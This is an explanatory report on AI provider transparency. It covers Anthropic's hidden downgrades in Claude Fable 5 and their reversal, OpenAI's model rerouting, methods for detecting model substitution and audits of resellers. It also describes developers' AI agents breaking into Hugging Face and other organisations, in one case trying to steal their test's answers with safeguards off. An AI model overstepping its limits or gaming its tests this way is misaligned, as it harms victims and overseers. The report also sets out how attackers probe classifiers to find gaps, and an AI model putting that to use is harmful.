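A developer's staff may have a better model than the public has. A developer can also make an undisclosed downgrade, giving customers weaker service than the model they are paying for offers, without telling them. Anthropic built such downgrades into Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. It described them in the model's 319-page system card, and AI researchers objected within hours. Anthropic announced the next day that it would make the downgrades visible.

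### The passage in the system card

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, listed three kinds of request that Fable 5 would not answer itself: questions about cybersecurity, questions about biology or chemistry, and attempts at distillation. These went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user could see the switch.

Anthropic left a fourth kind of request out of the post. The system card also covered work on building frontier large language models, the type of AI system that Claude and ChatGPT are. Anthropic's examples were software for the first stage of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage on 10 June. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, and the safeguards would "not be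 visible to the user". Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text of a request before the model receives it.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

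Fable 5 was still answering, so the reply would have correctly named it as the model. A customer who checked that name against the model they had requested would have found nothing wrong. They would presumably also have paid the full price, twice that of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their traffic. If they each sent ten times the average, as an AI company might, the share would have been about 3%.

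It is unclear how much worse the answers were. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an assurance from Anthropic's system card that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". But elsewhere the system card says that early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5. Anthropic said that the launched version did not increase the model's apparent distress, but that does not show whether it made the answers worse.

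### Why Anthropic wanted the limits

Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect developers who were willing to break those terms.

A spokesperson later also cited national security as a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the company's argument that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Anthropic did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their own chips.

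Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping its best model from helping competitors. Mowshowitz considers that a legitimate reason too, and a company can have all three reasons at once. But these are reasons to restrict the model, and Anthropic could have restricted it openly, as it did for hacking and biology.

### What the researchers objected to

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken machine-learning work without telling the user. In his post of 9 June, which WinBuzzer reproduced, he warned that the policy could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of his own, and might attract the attention of competition authorities.

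Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, explained his objections in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic could restrict cybersecurity and biology, where users got a notice, even if the classifiers were frustratingly sensitive. But he said he could no longer trust the best model in the world in his own field, and he asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well.

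Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic's lead would grow because it would keep using its top model for frontier research while weakening it for anyone else who tried. He proposed instead that the company with the top model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else have access. Outsiders would struggle to enforce that rule because they cannot see how a company uses its models internally.

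Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. His example goes beyond the narrow list in the system card. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer about training a model could not have checked whether Anthropic's classifier flagged only the requests the company intended.

These critics were reacting to a paragraph in Anthropic's system card, not to weakened answers they had caught. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the limits, since outsiders might never have learned of them otherwise.

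### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the policy change on 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Requests that triggered the safeguard would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic rewrote the system card on 11 June, according to its changelog. It kept an account of the earlier safeguards' possible effects on the model's welfare but removed the original description of the safeguards, so readers now have to rely on people who quoted it, such as Willison and Lambert. Some news reports about the original policy are unreliable. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it silently switched users to a less capable model, and WinBuzzer described it as a safeguard against distillation.

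The hidden limits probably affected public users for three days at most, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on 12 June under the US export control order. The episode still damaged trust. Goldman noted that developers had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust. In a second post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy and said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Howard's objection still applied because Anthropic kept the restriction.

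### Visible and hidden safeguards

Anthropic's developer account explained why the company had hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. A hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, and it let Anthropic release the model quickly with "very few false positives" (harmless requests wrongly flagged).

Probing a visible safeguard works like this:

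1. An attacker sends a forbidden request and gets a notice that another model has answered.
2. The attacker rewords the request or splits it into smaller, more innocent-looking parts.
3. The attacker repeats this until the notice stops appearing, and then knows roughly which requests the classifier misses.

To stop this, a developer has to block not only the dangerous subject but also many harmless requests close to it. When a safeguard is hidden, the attacker always gets an answer from the requested model and has to work out whether the answer is bad. Mowshowitz finds this logic sound and thinks Anthropic was trying to inconvenience as few people as possible.

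The argument is weaker for AI development than for many other subjects. An AI company can measure whether a training program runs correctly and how fast, and can compare Fable 5's code with its own engineers' work. Anthropic had also published the policy, so a well-funded competitor knew what to look for. A student or a small research group would have had more trouble noticing a downgrade, so the secrecy might have worked best on the people Anthropic was least worried about.

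Hidden safeguards also make false alarms harder to correct. A user who sees a notice can reword the request, use another tool or complain, but someone who gets a quietly weakened answer has no particular reason to complain. Anthropic would therefore have lost much of the feedback that shows where a classifier goes wrong. Mowshowitz reports that many people on Twitter were confident the true rate was well above 0.03%. They had no good way to test that, and Anthropic could not easily convince them otherwise.

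Mowshowitz thinks the suspicion did more harm than the limits. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million requests. At Anthropic's estimated rate, the hidden limits would affect 300 of them. A visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often would affect 3,000, but the user knows each time what happened and still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. If users worry about hidden interference in just 3% of requests, that is 30,000 requests. These numbers are illustrative, but a safeguard that rarely triggers can still be a bad choice if it makes users doubt many more requests than it affects.

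He also points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users cannot see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent content. But such training is normally part of the model that everyone gets, so a tester can measure its effects and other people can repeat the test. Anthropic's hidden limits depended on how a classifier labelled each request, so two similar questions could have received answers of different quality.

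### How a hidden downgrade distorts research

A researcher might ask Fable 5, in separate requests, to write two versions of a training program, and then compare their speed. If the classifier flagged only the first request, Anthropic's intervention might make that version slower. The researcher could then choose the second design and publish the comparison, and other groups could build on it, with no sign in Fable 5's replies that the experiment should be repeated.

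Tests of whether AI can speed up AI research would have been especially vulnerable to hidden downgrades, because they use much the same tasks that Anthropic was limiting. METR tested Mythos 5 and agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the company's researchers. An evaluator who simply bought access to Fable 5 might have reached the same conclusion because Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model.

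Visible fallback changes scores too, but a tester can account for it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 triggered a safeguard in 20.9% of its attempts, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. With a hidden limit, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score.

rentierdigital, a personal blog, describes a more extreme case from just after Fable 5 returned to public sale. A benchmark project called BridgeMind reran its tests, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of the twelve tasks had gone to Opus 4.8 partway through, and BridgeMind had scored each of those as zero. The figures are unverified. If they are right, the safeguards were interrupting a lot of ordinary programming, which supports Anthropic's warning about false alarms. But BridgeMind could also see why the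 score had collapsed.

In the system card, Anthropic also assessed the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies on its own initiative. Mowshowitz noticed the tension between this assessment and the new restrictions. An engineer at such a company who received bad code from Fable 5 could not have told whether the model had made an ordinary mistake, had misbehaved, or was under one of Anthropic's hidden limits.

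### GPT-5.3-Codex in February

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls it the most capable model of its kind to date. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that requires extra safeguards.

A week later, a paying customer noticed that the model had suddenly become slower and felt very different. The customer switched on detailed logs, found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead, and posted the evidence in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News. According to a comment in the thread, the switching returned even after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

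OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious hacking activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that area. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that the monitors could mistake legitimate work for an attack. The checks applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Affected users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified users.

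A bug may have made matters worse. In a separate Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, a user, not OpenAI, wrote that the company had wrongly flagged some accounts and appeared to have fixed the problem.

OpenAI had announced on launch day that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity. It later added notices about the switching, first in a test version of its command-line tool, and said they would reach all its other apps within days. The model's name also appeared in API request logs. The February case differs most from Fable 5's hidden limits in that OpenAI recorded the change of model, so a user who suspected a switch could find it.

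### Policy, notice and record

A developer can be open about downgrades in three ways. It can publish a policy in advance saying that some requests will get weaker service. It can notify a user when it downgrades a particular answer. It can also keep a record that the user can check afterwards.

| Safeguard | Published policy | Notice at the time | Record for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, mid-February | Monitoring announced at launch | None for at least some users | GPT-5.2's name in the logs |
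| Fable 5, AI development, 9 June | System card only | None | None known; Fable 5 still answered |
| Fable 5, AI development, after the change | System card and help pages | Notice in apps, reason for refusal in the API | Name of the answering model |

Researchers could use a policy to object to Fable 5's hidden limits, but they could not tell from it which of their results to discard. The Codex customer was able to prove what had happened from a log, but had to become suspicious first and know where to look. Most chatbot users would not become suspicious or know where to look, so they need a notice.

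A record could also help when a developer has a good reason not to notify users immediately. If Anthropic had told users after 30 days which answers it had weakened, attackers would have had to probe very slowly, and researchers could still have corrected their work. Researchers might already have acted on the weakened answers by then, so a delayed notice would be a compromise.

### How the two companies handle flagged requests now

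When a fallback occurs in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check files, web search results and other material the model receives, so a user can trigger them without typing anything about a restricted subject.

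The restriction on AI development now also covers software for certain non-standard chips and applies to some of Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes such requests to Opus 5, which has no classifier for them. Both Opus models block distillation attempts that try to extract their internal reasoning, with no fallback to another model.

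Anthropic gives API customers a category for each refusal where one applies. The code for AI development is "frontier_llm". If a customer has set up a fallback and receives answers piece by piece, a classifier may interrupt Fable 5 partway through an answer and another model will finish it. The opening message will already have named Fable 5, so software that saves only that message will record the wrong model.

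Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for some requests that it refuses before giving any answer, including those about AI development, so an attacker pays for each failed attempt. Honest users pay for false alarms too, but Anthropic says these are rare in the categories where it charges. If so, by September the company had a visible safeguard with few false alarms, about three months after it chose a hidden one to get the same result quickly.

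OpenAI also changed its approach. For some GPT-5.6 models, it runs an extra safety check and tells the user that the response may take longer. If the answer passes, the user gets it from the model they chose. The user may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable, and OpenAI promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control". A lot of risky-looking activity can temporarily trigger the check on every request from an account, including harmless ones. This slows responses but does not secretly switch the user to a weaker model. OpenAI wrote this guidance before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, so it does not establish how GPT-6 Astra handles flagged requests.

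## Testing from outside which model is answering

The customer who caught OpenAI switching from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 found the name GPT-5.2 in a log. Model substitution means answering with a different model from the one the provider advertised or sold. A provider that does this on purpose is unlikely to log the real model's name.

A provider can save money by substituting a model that is cheaper to run. The substitute could be a smaller model, an older one, or a quantised copy of the requested model, which stores each weight with fewer digits and so needs less memory. Using the substitute for only some requests saves less but is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper by Will Cai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the main ways of detecting such swaps and found that most failed against at least one trick.

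### Comparing test scores

The simplest check is to give the service a test and compare its score with the named model's known score. Suppose the named model gets 90% of the questions right and the substitute gets 80%. If the provider swaps one request in ten, the expected score is 89%. The tester then needs about this many questions:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

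Here *p*₀ is the named model's score and *p*₁ is the score expected with the swap. The value 1.645 limits the chance of accusing an honest provider to 5% in a one-sided test for low scores. The value 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real swap (the test's power) at 80%.

For a complete swap, the formula gives [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 70 questions. For a swap on one request in ten, it gives [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.313) / 0.01]², or about 5,700 questions.

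| Share of requests swapped | Expected score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 70 |
| Half | 85% | 250 |
| A quarter | 87.5% | 950 |
| One in ten | 89% | 5,700 |
| One in twenty | 89.5% | 22,600 |

Halving the share of swapped requests roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula squares the gap between the scores. The formula also assumes the tester knows the named model's score exactly. If the tester has to measure that score too, both the named model and the service being tested must be asked about twice as many questions.

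Real gaps can be much smaller than ten points. Cai and colleagues compared five open models with quantised copies of them. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. By the formula above, a tester would need about 97,000 questions to detect even a complete swap, far more than MMLU contains. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the quantised copy scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. Most users would not notice such differences, but they matter to a researcher who has to say which model produced a result.

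A dishonest provider can also interfere with the test by recognising well-known questions and sending only those to the real model. It can also hide its temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and blame a low score on the setting.

### Comparing the text of the answers

A score records only whether each answer was right, but its wording contains much more information. A tester can collect answers from the service and from a trusted reference copy of the named model, then check whether one model could have written both sets.

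Cai's team first trained classifiers to tell original models from quantised ones by their style, using 10,000 samples of each version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Style is more useful for detecting a switch to a different model. In earlier research, similar classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%.

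The team then tried model equality testing (MET), a statistical method that compares two sets of answers by measuring how often answers have the same token in the same position, both within each set and between the sets. If the same model wrote both sets, agreement between them should be about as high as agreement within them. The tester shuffles answers between the sets many times to see how big a difference chance would produce. On a smaller model, the test detected a complete swap to a quantised copy less than 20% of the time. It did better on a larger model, but when the provider swapped only one request in five, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

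Honest services also give different answers from a reference copy. Cai's team sent 100 questions to several services running Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the models set to always choose the most probable next token. The answers never exactly matched those from the team's own copies, probably because graphics chips do arithmetic in slightly different orders and providers use different software.

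Newer methods use questions whose answers vary a lot from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number, colour or city, in four languages. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The study collected 326,047 answers and cost $34.44. A check with 240 one-word answers wrongly rejected about 9.5% of genuine models and accepted about 9.5% of impostors.

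Such questions can also make partial swaps much cheaper to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for "tells", answers that the named model almost never gives but the substitute gives often. If the substitute gives a tell in a share *q* of its answers, and the provider swaps a share *f* of requests, then a tester who accepts a chance *δ* of missing the swap needs

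*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*f* × *q*)

requests. With one request in ten swapped, a tell in half of the substitute's answers, and a 20% chance of missing the swap, that is 33 requests, compared with 5,700 test questions for the same power. But the named model must then give a tell no more than about once in 660 answers, or the test will accuse too many honest providers.

Closely related models may have no such tells, and the number of requests then grows with the square again. In an experiment with 17 models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin caught a 30% swap 85% of the time on average using 80 requests, with 1.7% false alarms. That average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to test, and many of the rest were close relatives. A provider that cheats is quite likely to choose a close relative, because users are less likely to notice.

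### Token probabilities

A model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely ones. Copies of the same model should give nearly the same probabilities for the same text. Cai's team considered comparing these probabilities the strongest software check, although they varied slightly between two kinds of Nvidia chip and between two programs for running models.

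A tester can't use this check if the provider withholds the probabilities. In March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. The tester also needs a copy of the named model's weights to work out what the probabilities should be. That rules out Claude and the GPT models whose weights OpenAI keeps private, even when the API returns probabilities.

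### API-TAIL

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a way to use probabilities when the service returns only text. The tester still needs the named model's weights, but calculates the probabilities on a local copy. The method, published in October, works as follows:

1. The tester runs the returned text through the local copy and calculates how surprising each token is (the negative logarithm of its probability).
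2. For each answer, the tester calculates *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*². Here *s* is a token's surprise, *H* is the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and *σ*² is the variance.
3. The tester finds the one temperature that brings the sum of all the *z* scores closest to zero.
4. The tester counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

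The third step adjusts the temperature to account for legitimate differences between providers. A provider that uses an unusual temperature or adds its own instructions makes all its answers somewhat more or less surprising, and the adjustment removes most of that shift. After a partial swap, a few answers still look strange at any reasonable temperature.

To decide how many strange answers are too many, the researchers ran the named model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations in each experiment. For each configuration, they found the count that a batch of genuine answers would exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest count as the threshold. They then tried the test on 26 real services that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When they set the threshold without configurations that discourage repetition,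 the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of one set of trials.

The table shows the chance of detecting a model swap using 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Named model | Substitute | Answers | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
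| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The test caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and answer length. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not fix the blind spot in the third row. The test easily caught the same older model when it ran on another provider's computers and supplied a quarter of the answers, so detection depends on how the substitute is run as well as on which model it is.

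MET and another rival test, which ranks each answer among answers from a local copy, never caught a 10% swap in the short-answer trials. Three simpler counts caught it at most 13% of the time. API-TAIL's creators ran this comparison, adapted the rivals to it, and made every test allow for the same wide range of honest configurations, so a score of zero here doesn't mean a test is useless. In a separate trial with complete swaps between known models, MET caught about four in five.

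A flag from API-TAIL also doesn't prove cheating. The test flagged one provider, which openly adds its own instructions to requests, in 79% of short-answer trials and 99% of long-answer ones. But a check costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics chip, so a customer could repeat it and then ask the provider for an explanation.

### Audits of resellers

Resellers have a stronger motive than developers to substitute another model, because they pay for each request they pass on. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini through their own accounts, often in countries that the developers do not serve. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones in late 2025. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis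 on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways, which offer several companies' models through one account. Bruckner and the Qin team also compared providers that offer the same model.

| Audit | Comparison | Sample | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | Three resellers with official APIs | 24 combinations of reseller and model | 11 matched a different model (46%) |
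| Lin and colleagues | Ten gateways with official APIs | 275 answers per model at each gateway | In 4 of 31 combinations (13%), under half the answers matched the named model |
| Bruckner | Providers of the same model with each other | 34 pairs | 10 pairs differed markedly (29%) |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Providers of one open model with each other | 15 pairs | 14 pairs differed detectably (93%) |

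The last figure is the highest, but it is the weakest evidence of cheating. The researchers attribute those differences to quantisation and to the software that runs the model. Bruckner also lists harmless explanations for his results, including updated weights. He counted two providers' answers as markedly different if they were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. That threshold is well below the typical distance between two different models.

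The reseller audit has the best evidence of substitution. The model that two of the three resellers sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, so testing 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm, rather than the eleven flags observed.

But four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one the reseller named, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would not normally do that to save money. The method may have confused related models, or the reseller may have run one model under two names for convenience. One reseller that appeared to answer Gemini 2.0 Flash requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash charged about seven times the official price, so it could afford the newer model.

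Lin and colleagues found an extreme case at one gateway, where only 13% of the supposed GPT-5 answers looked like GPT-5. Their method recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own API. Another gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. They disguise the gateways' names in the paper, so the gateways' customers can't easily use the results.

A service can pass an identity test and still give poor answers. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test but scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but cut its thinking time to save money. They found no sign that a higher price meant more accurate answers, although with only 24 combinations they could have missed a modest effect.

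### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running. It relies on a protected part of the computer, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner cannot secretly alter. Cai's team built a service of this kind, which works roughly like this:

1. As the computer starts, the processor calculates a hash of the core software. That software then checks the rest of the disk, including the program that runs the model.
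2. The program calculates a hash of the model's weights and checks that it is the expected one.
3. The program creates an encryption key, and the processor signs a report of its measurements.
4. The customer checks the signature and the measurements, then uses the key to connect directly to the protected program.

The team measured how much the protection slows the service, using Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected service produced 3% fewer tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Speed is therefore not a serious obstacle. However, the provider has to offer attestation and let outsiders inspect the program that runs the model, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

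Attestation works with private weights but establishes less. Anyone can hash an open model's weights and compare the result with the report. For a private model, customers can confirm only that the name refers to the same weights every time, not how good those weights are.

Checking the weights would not have exposed the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 either, because Anthropic could have applied them without changing the stored weights. A customer would have had to check all the software that handled the request, including the classifiers, which Anthropic has good reason to hide from attackers.

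### Restricted models and other people's accounts

The reseller audits used the official APIs as their reference. That is reasonable for catching a dishonest reseller, but it assumes that OpenAI and Google serve the right models themselves. If a developer gave every customer a weaker version from the first day, the reference would also be the weaker version, and the test would not detect the difference.

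Outsiders usually have no reference for a restricted model. A fingerprint test of the model that the Discord group showed Bloomberg could have ruled out the public models, but could not have confirmed that it was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's test scores, so a result far above every public model's would have been good evidence that a stronger model was answering, but would not have shown which one.

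Mythos 5.1 is a partial exception because Fable 5.1 has the same weights and is sold publicly. A tester could expose a supposed Mythos 5.1 as fake if its answers matched those of an open Qwen model. If they matched those of Fable 5.1, the tester would still have to find out which safeguards were in place. The cheapest fingerprints may not work here, because Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before answering.

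Even a perfect test shows only which model is answering the tester. OpenAI's model switching in February applied to whole accounts, so an auditor whose account was unaffected would have found GPT-5.3-Codex answering normally. Similarly, a provider could give one favoured customer a stronger model under the public model's name, and nobody else's tests would reveal it.

Two customers could send the same questions from their own accounts and compare the answers. They would not need a reference copy of the model. A clear difference would give them a reason to ask the provider for an explanation. But both customers have to agree to take part, and a company that wants to hide its access to a better model has good reason to refuse.

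## What attacks and data centres reveal about who has what

Outsiders who can't query a model may still see what it does, such as breaking into another company, or find the data centre where it runs. In 2026, several break-ins turned out to have been carried out by AI developers' own agents, and the victims had to work out who was responsible.

### An attacker that Hugging Face could not identify

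AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack.

Hugging Face did not know who had sent the agents. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not determined which language model the agents used, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. The provider of a hosted model would probably have had records of the attack, but an attacker can run an open-weight model on their own computers, in which case perhaps nobody else has any records.

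According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face first tried using frontier models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious software. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, an open model.

On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, were probably responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's August talk about the incident. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

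Hugging Face knew which credentials the attacker had used, and OpenAI had found the same ones in its investigation. The companies could make this connection only by comparing what they knew. OpenAI might eventually have found another link as it kept investigating, but Hugging Face had no way to search OpenAI's logs.

OpenAI had the logs, but it didn't identify its agents until a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. According to Willison's timeline, the agents had also caused an outage inside OpenAI on 4 July, which was an earlier sign that something was wrong. OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI would have noticed a customer doing this sooner than it noticed its own agents.

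### What the victim could find out, and what it needed from OpenAI

On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company had recovered about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that some came from Hugging Face's own logs and the rest from logs the agents had left on an outside computer. A victim that never found such a computer would have a much less complete record.

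Hugging Face could use these records to establish when the agents arrived, what they did and which data they reached. It also concluded that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their test, but it published that conclusion after OpenAI had come forward. It would have struggled to recognise this aim without knowing that there was a test.

Only OpenAI could say with confidence which models were involved. Its report names GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. It has since deactivated and encrypted the research model, according to The Hacker News.

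A restricted release makes attribution easier, at least for someone who can see the access list. If investigators had recognised GPT-5.6 Sol from the attack alone, they would probably have suspected an ordinary customer, because the government had cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. In late June, only about 20 organisations had it, so the list of suspects would have been short.

A skilful attack is weak evidence that the attacker has a secret model. A model can achieve more when its safeguards are off, when it has days to keep trying, or when many copies work together, and an attacker could do all of this with an open model. A very difficult attack might rule out the weakest models, but investigators could still confuse a better model with a bigger computing budget.

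### Victims that heard later

OpenAI reviewed the incident and found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners but did not name them. The public did not learn whose accounts they were, apart from a Reuters report, cited by The Hacker News, that a customer of Modal Labs was among those affected.

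The longest known delay in telling a victim involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A developer's agents entered a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. Some of that time may have passed before the developer noticed, and a reporting law can shorten only the time between noticing and telling the government.

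Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed three such breaches, which came from misconfigured tests dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Even a victim that recognised Claude's style could not have used it to tell whether the attacker was a customer, a vetted partner or Anthropic itself.

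| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Publication | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | About 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI |
| Accounts on four other services | During the same incident | OpenAI's later review | Still under way in late July | Late July, without names | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear | Unclear |
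| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear; Anthropic announced it |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have discovered an intrusion by itself. It is a technology company with its own security team, yet it could not name the attacker. A smaller organisation might never learn of a break-in unless the developer told it.

### From megawatts to chips

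Data centres are harder to hide than software. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index, also estimates how much power they can use. In September 2026 it estimated that Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, could use about 946 megawatts (MW), more than any other AI data centre in operation.

An accelerator is a chip designed for AI work. The number of accelerators in a data centre is roughly

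*N* = *P* × (1 − *o*) / *p*

where *P* is the site's power, *o* is the share that goes to cooling and other overheads, and *p* is the power per accelerator, including its share of the rack. If *p* is 1.8 kilowatts (kW) and overheads are zero, Colossus 2 has room for about 525,000 accelerators. If overheads take a fifth of the power, the figure falls to about 420,000.

The 1.8 kW figure is a rough assumption for recent chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 1 kW for the computing power of one H100, an older Nvidia accelerator. At that rate, the site could run about 946,000 H100s. Newer chips use more electricity but also do more work, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power unless one knows the type.

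The power estimate can also be wrong. When Epoch estimates a site's capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, TechSpot reports that the result can vary by as much as a factor of two depending on how fast the fans spin.

### What images, permits and sales records add

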